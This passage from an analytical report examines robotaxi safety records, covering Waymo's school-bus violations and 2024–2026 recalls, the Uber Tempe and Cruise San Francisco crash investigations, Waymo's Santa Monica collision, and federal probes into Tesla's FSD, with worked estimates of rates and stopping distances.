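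The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even though a majority came after it, because the period after it was much longer. Austin's school year was only 13 weeks old when Waymo finished the update. If NHTSA's count runs to November 2026, it covers nearly three times as many school weeks after the update as before, and Waymo's weekly mileage had almost doubled by the spring. At an unchanged rate per mile, more than four in five incidents would have come after the update. The rate fell by nearly 80 percent if the true share was barely over half, but did not fall at all if the share was 90 percent. NHTSA could settle whether the rate fell by publishing the share, even without the total.

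The statement also suggests that the public has heard of only some of the incidents. If NHTSA counted all 19 of Austin's early violations, at least 20 incidents must have followed the fix, but Austin's published totals include only five of those. But NHTSA's summary lists eight citations from Austin in its public column, so the agency may not have counted all 19.

Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has "received no citations since March". But schools were closed for much of the summer, and a citation requires a camera or a police officer. The case Waymo's own monitoring found on 22 September led to no citation. The injury record is better. Waymo reported no collisions from the fault in the recall, and no child in Austin had been struck as of March 2026, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

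### Are human drivers worse?

When Waymo announced the recall, it said it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios. Its safety board had looked at how often human drivers pass stopped buses, but the recall report includes no figures. In public, the company has mostly cited its low rate of injury crashes with pedestrians, which does not measure how often its cars pass a bus illegally.

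In a rough comparison, Waymo's share of illegal school bus passes in Austin is about ten times its share of the area's cars. Austin's cameras now record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, according to School Transportation News, and Waymo's 24 violations are 0.34 percent of that. Koopman puts Waymo's Austin fleet at 200 cars, in an area with about 700,000 residents and two cars per household. That would be perhaps 600,000 cars, of which Waymo had about 0.03 percent.

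But based on NHTSA's figures from October 2025, each Waymo drives about 1,000 miles a week, more than four times as far as a typical private car. Waymo's share of the violations was a little over twice its share of the miles driven. If the 7,000 passes happened over a full school year and Waymo's 24 over only about half of one, the ratio is between four and five.

The same cameras recorded both groups' violations, so this comparison is good evidence that Waymo's cars did worse than human drivers in the autumn of 2025. It is weak evidence about the updated software, because 19 of the 24 violations happened before Waymo had finished installing the fix.

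The district also argues that human drivers learn from their tickets, because about 98 percent of those ticketed in the first semester did not get a second ticket. Koopman concludes that they are more trainable than a robotaxi. The figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because only about 1 percent of Austin's cars get such a ticket. Roughly 99 percent of ticketed drivers would therefore avoid a second one even if they had learned nothing and were no more likely than average to get one. Total violations fell from between 10,000 and 12,000 a year before the camera program to about 7,000 now, which is better evidence that tickets work.

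For the updated software, a different rough calculation favors Waymo. In January 2026 Waymo said that its cars encountered school buses thousands of times a week and that their performance was "superior to human drivers", according to Education Week. If that means 2,000 encounters a week with buses whose signals are on, there would be 10,000 encounters in five school weeks, and five known violations would be one per 2,000 encounters.

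If each of Austin's 519 buses makes 40 stops a day on 175 school days, and two drivers have to wait at each stop, then human drivers' 7,000 violations a year come to about one per 1,000 encounters. Waymo's rate would be half that. But the Waymo figure combines encounters from every city with violations from Austin alone, which understates its rate, and different guesses about the number of stops or waiting drivers could reverse the result.

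We could settle the question by comparing Waymo's cars since 17 November 2025 with human drivers at the same stops, using the number of illegal passes per encounter with a stopped bus whose signals are on. Waymo should be able to calculate its rate from its own logs, and NHTSA has asked how many times each car has encountered a stopped school bus. Cameras already record human drivers' violations, so only the number of drivers who wait is missing. A school district could estimate that number by watching the full video from a few hundred stops.

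As calculated in the previous section, about 3,000 encounters without a violation would show that Waymo's cars pass fewer than one signalling bus in 1,000. If Waymo really meets thousands of these buses a week, it could collect that data quickly. A rate that low might be better than the average Austin driver's. Koopman argues for a stricter standard, under which a robotaxi must be at least as safe in each situation as a careful and competent driver, and such a driver would almost never pass a bus with its stop arm out.

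## Closed lanes, flooded roads, gates and police signals

Waymo had filed eight recalls by the end of November 2026. The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* counted six up to June, and Waymo filed two more on 19 November. Two of the eight concerned closed freeway lanes. The others concerned school buses, flooded roads, police hand signals, gates and chains, a utility pole, and a towed pickup.

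The number of vehicles in a recall doesn't measure how serious the error was. Waymo's cars share their software, so a recall usually covers most of the driverless fleet, and the number rose from 444 in February 2024 to 4,488 in November 2026 mainly because the fleet grew. More useful questions are what the car detected, what it then did, and whether the same thing happened again after the remedy. These are harder to answer because Waymo left the box for the cause empty in its 2026 recall reports on flooding and construction zones, so the only official explanation is a one-sentence description of the defect.

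### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering the public freeway rides in November 2025, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). The first errors covered by the recall happened five months later in Phoenix. One car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs and entered construction zones. The cars did not recognize the signs, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

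Road authorities had planned these closures, so a company can in principle mark the ramps as closed before any car gets there. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes of roughly this kind, which improved how its cars identified and responded to closures.

A month later, on 18 May, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area made a different mistake when they drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes where construction was under way. Knowing about a closure in advance helps less with this kind of mistake, because the car still has to work out where the cones begin and which lane they close. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

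The recall report says this happened because the software failed to recognize the construction zone, wrongly gave priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. A passenger's account suggests that those hazards might have included converging lanes. Elliot Slade told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out" as it came to a merge.

The two reasons can also combine. In a made-up example, the planner gives every possible path a penalty and picks the path with the lowest. Staying in the open lane beside a merging truck carries a penalty of 8. Entering a closed lane carries a penalty of 20, but the software estimates only a 30 percent chance that this lane is closed, so the expected penalty is 6 and the car drives between the cones. If the estimate were 90 percent, the expected penalty would be 18 and the car would stay in the open lane. It would also stay if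 the penalty for entering a closed lane were doubled to 40, because the expected penalty would then be 12. Correcting either recognition or priority would have kept the car out, so it makes little sense to call one of them the real cause. Waymo has not published how its planner weighs these things.

The June remedy addressed both. The new software was better at recognizing construction zones, gave them higher priority relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it might already be inside one. It also improved the response to emergency vehicles in these zones, probably because of a ride in May. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes how a Waymo carried a San Francisco couple through a construction zone at dangerous speed while police chased it. Beyond the car's software, Waymo changed how it identifies planned closures and gave remote workers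 more ways to help a car that had entered one.

Waymo started installing the software on 16 June, began returning to freeways on 25 June, and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. The same kind of error came back in the autumn, and Waymo filed a second recall for it, 26E086, on 19 November.

| What Waymo changed in 2026 | Main effect | Next known entries into closed lanes |
|---|---|---|
| April: operational changes | Better knowledge of planned closures | 18 May, seven cars |
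| June: software and operational changes | Better recognition, a higher priority for construction zones, lower speed | Eight incidents from 1 October to 6 November |
| 6 November: software update | Less exposure to closed lanes | 9 November, three cars |
| November: freeway pause | No driverless freeway trips | None known |

Accounts of the November incidents differ because they describe two groups of three cars. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) quotes a DMV statement that three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), the second recall report lists eight incidents up to 6 November and three more on 9 November. Most likely, the Burlingame cars are among the eight and the 9 November cars are a separate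 group.

If so, the 6 November update either failed within three days or had not reached those three cars. Waymo meant the update to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall report quoted by Wilkins. This sounds more like keeping the cars away from closures than improving how they handle them.

It is hard to tell whether the June remedy did any good. The second recall lists nothing between the return to freeways on 25 June and 1 October, which is 14 weeks. But the first recall lists nothing for the five months before April either, when the old software was driving, so a quiet spell of 14 weeks is weak evidence of an improvement. (When Waymo restricted freeway driving on 19 May, it also took into account "other events" that the report does not describe, so the early months may have been less quiet than they look.)

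The entries were also clustered. The two recalls describe 24, and if the Burlingame cars are among the eight, 18 of them happened on just four days. Some of these cars probably met the same closure, so several entries may come from the software misreading one arrangement of cones. That would make the statistics weaker than a count of 24 suggests. It would also mean that Waymo could have prevented some entries by closing a stretch of freeway to the whole fleet as soon as the first car went wrong. On 18 May no such measure stopped the seventh car, possibly because all seven arrived within a few minutes.

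### The freeway ban

California's ban on driverless Waymos on its freeways took effect on 11 November, and the DMV announced it on 17 November. The ban covers both commercial service and driverless testing. The DMV found an "imminent hazard" because Waymos had repeatedly entered zones where construction workers were present. According to Paoletto, the DMV also considered that earlier corrective actions had not stopped this. Waymo may resume driverless freeway driving once it shows the DMV that it has fixed the problem. Until then, it plans to keep testing on highways with a trained specialist in the car.

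Waymo also stopped driverless freeway trips elsewhere. It had been making them in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). In late November, the pause was still the only remedy for the second recall. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Waymo was working on a permanent remedy.

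Waymo says that none of the 11 closed-lane entries in the second recall caused a collision or an injury. That is good news, but the sample is very small. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, and assuming the entries were independent, it shows with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than about one entry in four ends in a collision. Waymo's low injury rate can't settle how dangerous these entries are, because the published comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways. The DMV had reason to treat a car at speed among road workers as a hazard before anyone was hurt.

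The November recalls cover 4,488 fifth- and sixth-generation cars. Some press reports put the number at 3,871, as The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* notes. That figure is from the June recall, which covered only fifth-generation cars that could drive on freeways without a driver.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car only slowed down before driving in. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a defect that may cause a car on faster roads to slow but not stop when it detects a lane that may be impassable.

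So the perception system worked at least partly, and the mistake was in how the car responded to the warning. Slowing down is usually a sensible response to something the software can't interpret, because it gives the sensors more time and makes a collision less severe. But the water is just as deep at a lower speed. An attentive driver who can't tell how deep it is would use the extra time to look, and would then stop or turn round.

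If Waymo had programmed its cars to stop whenever they detected possible flooding, they would also have stopped on passable roads. Suppose the software flags 1,000 wet stretches as possibly impassable, and 10 of them are. Stopping at every one would avoid the 10 floods but needlessly block the road 990 times, with traffic coming up behind at 40 mph, while driving slowly through every one would take the car into all 10 floods. To do better than either, the software has to estimate the water's depth, perhaps from whether the kerb and lane paint have disappeared or how high the water comes on other cars' wheels.

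Speed makes this harder. With the same half-second delay and firm braking as in the ball example, a car needs about 36 metres to stop from 40 mph and 16 metres from 25 mph. At 40 mph, it has to decide from more than twice as far away, or slow down early enough to decide later. This may be why the recall concerns only faster roads, though Waymo does not give a reason.

On the day of the incident, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain as an interim remedy and left the driving software unchanged. It added weather restrictions and changed its maps to keep cars off faster roads when and where flooding was likely. Such a change is quick because it needs no retraining, and it adds no new driving behaviour that might go wrong elsewhere, as the August 2025 release did with school buses. All 3,791 cars had the new limits the same day, four days before Waymo's safety board decided on a recall.

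The restrictions only work for floods that somebody can anticipate. If a water main burst on a dry afternoon, the cars would still be on the road with the old software.

Such restrictions also make the later record harder to interpret. If they prevented nine in ten encounters with floodwater, 90 percent fewer cars would drive into it, even though the chance of a mistake in each remaining encounter stayed the same. A year without an incident would then show mainly that Waymo is good at keeping its cars away from floods. The freeway pause has the same effect on the figures for closed lanes.

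Waymo called this an interim remedy and said it was developing a final one. In its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told Waymo to describe the final remedy in an amended report. It is unclear whether Waymo has since finished that remedy. The company moved faster on construction zones, and its amended report of 2 July described software already in every car.

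### Police hand signals

The other recall of 19 November concerns intersections where an officer directs traffic by hand. A Waymo might stop for an officer's signal but then enter the intersection without permission, the Chinese news site 界面 reported in *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026).

The recall followed a collision. According to Claims Journal, the Waymo had been following an officer's directions when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. The software had detected the officer, recognized the gesture and obeyed it, but then seems to have treated the order as lasting only while the officer was visible. A human driver who loses sight of the officer behind a passing truck assumes the officer is still there and the order still stands. The van in the German field test made a similar mistake with the bus in front of it.

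The obvious fix is to make the car follow an officer's order until something cancels it. The software then needs a rule for when the order ends, such as a new gesture, or a clear view of the intersection with no officer in it and the traffic lights working. Without such a rule, the car would be stuck if the officer left while a truck was blocking its view. Waymo has not said which rule it chose.

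The recall covers cars with software from before a 17 September update, and Waymo completed the update on 6 November. If the September software was the remedy, it took seven weeks to reach the whole fleet, while the school bus hotfix took 12 days to install. No cases are known since then, but less than a month has passed, and nobody has published how often Waymo cars encounter officers directing traffic.

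### The traffic break

On 6 November, the day Waymo finished that update, one of its cars on Highway 280 in San Francisco tried to get past California Highway Patrol cars that were conducting a traffic break. In a traffic break, Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, one or more patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass, usually to clear the road ahead for removing debris or dealing with an accident. According to Rivers, the Waymo drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

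The two November recalls, as the press describes them, concern closed lanes and intersections, and neither clearly covers traffic breaks. The June remedy improved how the cars respond to emergency vehicles, but only when the software detects that the car may be in a construction zone. A traffic break can happen on any stretch of freeway, so that improvement may not have applied.

Waymo has not given a cause, and the video alone isn't enough to determine one. The perception system may have missed the flashing lights. Or the software may have recognized the patrol cars but treated them as slow, weaving vehicles, which a driver would normally be right to pass with plenty of room. Determining which explanation is correct would require the car's logs.

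Hogan thinks the case shows that driving is social behaviour as much as rule-following. He didn't recognise the first traffic break he met, but he slowed down and stayed behind because police officers swerving across the road with their lights on obviously didn't want anyone to overtake. He thinks cars will have to learn such situations one at a time, "recall by recall". The long-tail model in an earlier section gives a reason to doubt that this can work if each remedy covers only the situation that prompted it. The June remedy's narrow condition about construction zones is a small example of this problem.

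### Gates, a utility pole and a towed pickup

Waymo's first three recalls came from collisions with things a human driver would see and avoid. KTVU's *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 self-driving cars after minor crashes* (2025) summarizes the first two. In February 2024, Waymo recalled 444 cars after two minor collisions in Arizona, because the software could wrongly predict how a towed vehicle would move. A towed vehicle follows the tow truck regardless of where its own wheels point, so a forecast based on how cars normally drive can easily be wrong.

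Later that year the company recalled more than 670 cars after one hit a wooden utility pole in Phoenix in May. KTVU did not report a cause. Because a pole doesn't move, the car can't have mispredicted its motion. The car must have failed to detect the pole, misjudged the pole's distance or its own position, or planned a path that came too close.

Waymo's third recall, in May 2025, covered 1,212 cars that might hit gates, chains and similar barriers across the road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), it applied to software that predated a release of 7 November 2024, which had ended the problem six months before Waymo filed the recall. Recall dates will therefore often be too late to show when the cars were making a particular mistake.

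None of Waymo's five later recalls concerns gates, poles or towed vehicles. This is only weak evidence that the remedies worked, because another collision with a gate would not necessarily lead to a recall. Waymo's very low count of single-vehicle injury crashes is weak evidence of this too, because most collisions with a chain or a gate injure nobody and so would not be included in it.

Hitting a gate or a pole is an elementary error that outsiders can look for directly, because the federal crash reports should include any new case. A car that drives into a closed lane and hits nothing leaves no such report, which is why the DMV, passengers and people with phones have mattered much more in the freeway case.

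### Seven recalls compared

In the table, "recurrence" means a known case of the same kind after Waymo had applied its remedy.

| Recall | Object or signal | Did the car detect it? | Cause given | Kind of remedy | Recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Towed pickup | Probably, since the error was in prediction | Wrong prediction of its movement | Software | No later recall |
| 2024, after a crash in May | Utility pole | Not stated | None in KTVU's account | Software | No later recall |
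| May 2025 (25E-034) | Gates and chains | Not stated | Software that could let the car hit a barrier | Software, released six months earlier | No later recall |
| May 2026 (26E026) | Floodwater on faster roads | Yes | Car slowed but did not stop | Interim: limits on weather and roads | None known |
| June 2026 (26E035) | Ramp-closure signs and cones | Signs: not recognized. Cones: unclear | Failed recognition, wrong priority, or both | Software and operational changes | Yes, from October 2026 |
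| November 2026 (26E086) | Closed freeway lanes | Unclear | Car may enter a closed lane and keep driving | Interim: no freeway driving | None known since the pause |
| November 2026 | Officer's hand signal | Yes, at first | Car did not stay stopped | Software | None known, after less than a month |

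## Crashes and violations under investigation

Investigators with access to a car's logs can establish far more about an error than most recall reports include in their short descriptions. The completed investigations of two older crashes, involving Uber and Cruise, show this in detail. The federal inquiries into a Waymo crash near a school and into Tesla's software have not yet produced final findings.

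### Uber in Tempe, March 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The automated driving system was in control, and an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The woman was crossing from the car's left, and the car was in the right lane at about 44 mph. This timeline comes from NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

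| Seconds before impact | What the software classified her as | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating several times | Along that lane or nowhere, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
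| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected her early enough for the car to stop. She was then about 350 feet (107 metres) away, and the car needed about 43 metres to stop, assuming a half-second delay and firm braking. She was still about 50 metres away when the software first classified her as a bicycle.

The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and from a goal typical of its class. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, that goal was normally to continue along the lane. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded its earlier positions. A single position gives no speed or direction, so the software usually treated the pedestrian as stationary after each change. When a classification lasted a little longer, the software assigned her the goal of a vehicle or a cyclist and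 predicted that she would travel along the next lane. Both predictions placed her outside the Volvo's path, although she was walking steadily towards it.

The car didn't need to classify the pedestrian correctly to brake, because her positions over two or three seconds would have shown that something was moving across the road. Some doubt about the classification was reasonable, since a person pushing a bicycle at night looks a little like several things.

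Even if the software had classified the woman as a pedestrian, which it never did, that might not have been enough. It assigned pedestrians a goal only when they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could predict that someone would cross only from their movement, and only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. Uber trained its operators to watch for people crossing away from crosswalks, and operators told the NTSB that they met them routinely, so such crossings were not rare events.

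The software recognized an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed the car to hold off braking for one second in an emergency, while the software checked the hazard or the operator took over, because the company worried that false alarms would cause violent braking. The operator got no alert when that second began. By the time it ended, the car could no longer avoid the pedestrian within its braking limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of a collision. With 0.2 seconds left, the car sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown.

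That second probably made the impact much harder. From the speeds in the NTSB's data, the car was about 22 metres away when it began. Braking at Uber's own maximum of 7 m/s² could not have stopped the car in that distance, but it would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to roughly 23. (This assumes that the brakes could build up force as quickly as Uber allowed after the crash. The earlier limit was four times lower.)

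Uber had also switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking while its own system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These results are a best case, because the manufacturer ran the simulation itself and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

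The operator, the last safeguard, looked down towards her phone for about five of the last six seconds before the crash, and records show that her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor management of safety risks among the contributing factors. The probable cause does not mention the discarded positions.

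Uber would not have found the problem from its earlier crash count. Its test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode since September 2016, and another vehicle had hit the test car in 33 of them. The fleet had also driven this route about 50,000 times.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed and to consider that pedestrians might cross anywhere. It also removed the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation of the same crash, the new software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The result shows that the changes addressed this crash, but a developer who already knows the scene is very likely to pass such a test, so tests on different scenes would be better evidence.

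### Cruise in San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph and stopped. It then moved towards the side of the road at up to 7.7 mph and dragged her about 20 feet, according to Smart Cities Dive. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors that Exponent found: the car failed to detect where the pedestrian was, misidentified which part of it had hit her, and miscalculated its own position. So it drove on when it should have made an emergency stop.

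Pulling over after a collision is usually sensible, provided the car's path is clear and nobody is underneath it. Most collisions are minor contacts between vehicles, and a car that stays in a traffic lane may block an ambulance or cause a second crash. Pulling over is also a standard way to reach a minimal risk condition. The Cruise car failed to detect that someone was underneath it, and it caused further harm by pulling over.

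After a collision, a self-driving car should be nearly certain that nobody is underneath it before it moves. Suppose that pulling over prevents one unit of harm after an ordinary collision but causes 1,000 units if somebody is under the car. Moving is then the better choice only if the chance that somebody is there is below about 1 in 1,000. These numbers are invented, but the car would also need to be nearly certain with any realistic ones. Failing to detect a pedestrian is not enough, because a person under the car may be where the sensors work worst. A human driver who had just hit someone and could no longer see them would assume that the person was underneath the car or very close to it.

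The car could therefore have avoided dragging her without knowing exactly where she was. It only had to detect that it had hit a person and stay still because her position was unknown. The report for Cruise concluded that a human driver would have done better, according to Fox Business.

The federal data count this as one crash with a serious injury, which leaves out most of what happened. Anyone sorting crashes by main contributor would probably name the hit-and-run driver. That is fair for how the crash began, but it omits the second movement, which the robotaxi alone caused.

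The public also learned about the dragging late. The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because Cruise had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Cruise acknowledged this when it released the reports. The California State Assembly mentions claims that Cruise had paused the video before the dragging. Cruise's consent order with NHTSA for incomplete reporting also arose from this crash.

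Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24 percent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The Department of Justice and the Securities and Exchange Commission opened inquiries. Cruise never regained its permit to operate without a human driver. Its owner, General Motors, announced in 2024 that it would stop funding the company. General Motors now uses Cruise's technology to improve Super Cruise, a driver-assistance system for private cars.

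### Waymo in Santa Monica, January 2026

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The empty car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned onto 24th Street. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and ran across the road between it and the large SUV ahead. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) adds that the road was dry and the weather clear. The girl reported minor injuries.

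The two federal accounts differ on why the SUV was stopped. The first, NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), dates from five days after the crash and says the girl ran from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB, drawing on video from the school and the car, describes the SUV as part of a queue at a stop sign. Either way, the SUV hid her from the approaching car. NHTSA also notes that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby.

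Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If the model is right, the car's quick reaction made the collision much less severe, since an impact at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph.

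A comparison between a Waymo and an imaginary human driver depends on how fast the human was driving before the conflict. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues describe the kind of model Waymo uses for such comparisons in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*. The model, called NIEON (non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict), represents a driver who always pays attention, but it estimates only how that driver reacts once a conflict has begun. Until then, the modelled human drives as the Waymo did, including at the same speed.

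Comparing the software with a modelled human driver is a reasonable way to isolate reactions. Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo simulated 16 conflicts based on fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The Waymo software avoided 12 collisions and the modelled human avoided 10. The difference is small, although the software also had the lower risk of serious injury in every case. The team treats avoiding a conflict in the first place as a separate skill. One of their examples, managing places where something blocks the driver's view, applies to the queue outside the school.

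Waymo's 14 mph figure does not show whether a careful driver would have been going slower. Koopman argues in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that a careful driver would have been. He thinks a child appearing between vehicles is ordinary near a school in the morning, writing that "it's called a Friday at school dropoff". In his view, the car should have been more cautious before the girl was visible.

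A slightly lower speed would probably have prevented the collision. When a car brakes equally hard over the same distance, the square of its starting speed minus the square of its final speed stays the same. This car slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph, so the difference is 17² − 6² = 253. With the same braking, it could have stopped from √253, or about 16 mph. From 15 mph, it would have stopped just before reaching her.

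The modelled human reacts later than the Waymo, so would have had to approach more slowly to stop in time. If both brake at about 7 m/s², the human could have stopped from about 13 mph. Because it reacted faster, the Waymo could have approached roughly 3 mph faster than that and still stopped. A human driver passing the queue at 12 mph would therefore have stopped in time, but one driving at 17 mph, as the Waymo was, would have done worse than it did.

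We don't know which of these is more typical of careful drivers on that street. The Waymo was well below the 25 mph speed limit at the crash site, but a 15 mph zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier. The car could have obeyed both limits, because going from 15 to 17 mph in the space available takes only gentle acceleration. Measuring how fast drivers pass the queue at drop-off time would help answer the question, but no such measurement appears to be public.

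In June, Waymo (2026) introduced ReD (Reference Driver), a model developed with the Dutch university TU Delft that can also represent how a competent driver anticipates risks before a conflict begins. The announcement does not apply ReD to the Santa Monica crash. Using it there would test the car's behaviour much better than the original comparison did, provided that Waymo also published the assumptions about what a driver expects near a school.

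After the crash, the car behaved differently from Cruise's. It stopped almost immediately, and a remote worker called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb.

Both federal investigations still seem to be open. In PE26001, NHTSA is examining whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school and the children nearby. It will also examine how Waymo intends its cars to drive in and around school zones, and the response after the impact. The NTSB was still determining the probable cause when it released its preliminary findings on 3 March 2026. In the crash statistics, the case is probably one of Waymo's few injury crashes with pedestrians, but that low count can't show whether this crash was avoidable.

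### Tesla's supervised software

Most federal investigations of Tesla's driving software concern FSD (Supervised) in customers' cars, where the driver must watch the road and remains responsible. NHTSA therefore has to ask both why the car made a mistake and whether the driver had a fair chance to correct it.

On 7 October 2025 it opened PE25012, which covers about 2.9 million cars. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 injuries and no deaths. They are mainly of three kinds:

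- **Red lights.** NHTSA had 18 complaints, one media report and six crash reports. Four of the six crashes caused injuries.
- **Opposing lanes.** There were 18 complaints, two media reports and two crash reports about cars that entered lanes of oncoming traffic, crossed double yellow lines or tried to turn the wrong way into a road.
- **Wrong lane at an intersection.** Six complaints, one media report and four crash reports describe cars that drove straight on from a turn-only lane or turned from a lane marked for going straight.

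Some complaints describe more than one kind, so the numbers overlap.

At least some of the cars that ran red lights had first stopped completely, which suggests that they initially responded to the light, much like the Waymos that stopped for a school bus and then passed it. Other complaints suggest a problem with perception. A driver in Houston reported that the software ran red lights and stopped at green ones (Carrier Management, 2025). Running red lights may well have several causes.

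Several incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem there. Engineers can test a fault that recurs in one place, but fixing it there does little for drivers elsewhere unless Tesla also found out what made that intersection difficult.

The violations also differ in how much time they give the driver to react. A car that pulls away from a red light at 2 m/s² takes about three seconds to cover the first 10 metres, so an attentive driver can often brake before it reaches the cross traffic. A sudden move into an oncoming lane may leave only a second or so. NHTSA is looking at how much time drivers have to react, including whether the software warned them about what it was going to do.

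By 3 December 2025 NHTSA had 62 complaints, up from 44 two months earlier, along with 14 crash reports and four media reports, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). The rise in complaints doesn't necessarily mean the software had got worse, because news of an investigation prompts people to complain. NHTSA told Tesla to provide the miles driven with FSD on and off, which would finally make it possible to calculate a rate. For each crash, it also asked for a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation, showing what the software perceived and planned and what the driver did, which is close to the detail the NTSB had for Tempe.

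The letter explicitly included violations at railroad crossings. NHTSA had already raised these with Tesla, according to Bloomberg Government's *NHTSA Raises Issue of Tesla FSD Failing at Rail Crossings* (2025). Six drivers told NBC News about problems at crossings, four of them with videos, and NBC found seven more videos online. These reports are too few to show how often the software fails, but a single failure in front of a train can be fatal. NHTSA has not published a separate count for crossings, and it does not appear to have announced an outcome for PE25012.

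The other large investigation concerns poor visibility, such as glare or dust. Tesla's software is supposed to detect when these conditions impair its cameras and warn the driver, and NHTSA is investigating whether it fails to do so. The agency opened the case in October 2024 and upgraded it in March 2026 to an engineering analysis, a step it must take before it can seek a recall. KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* reports nine incidents, one of them fatal, and six more crashes under review.

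The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023, but Tesla did not submit the required report until 27 June 2024. Tesla began work on an update the next day, according to Electrek. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in only three of the nine crashes, so it probably leaves most of the problem unsolved. NHTSA does not appear to have closed this case or obtained a recall.

A count of recent fatal crashes establishes little without an investigation. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identifies three more deadly crashes in which federal filings list Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system, or FSD as engaged. Redactions limit what the public can learn about them. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two cases in which a Tesla was standing still in a live traffic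 lane with driver assistance on. Tesla redacted the reasons, so outsiders can't tell whether the software stopped the car, the driver did, or something broke.

In Texas, a Tesla Model 3 ran into a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. It would therefore be a mistake to blame the software for every death with the system engaged, though the Tempe crash shows that the driver isn't always to blame either.

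### Tesla's robotaxis

Much less is publicly known about Tesla's robotaxis. In one of the railroad videos, from July 2025, a Tesla employee in the front seat had to step in at a crossing, according to the rider. Because a human was there to correct the car, this case is closer to a test drive than to driverless service.

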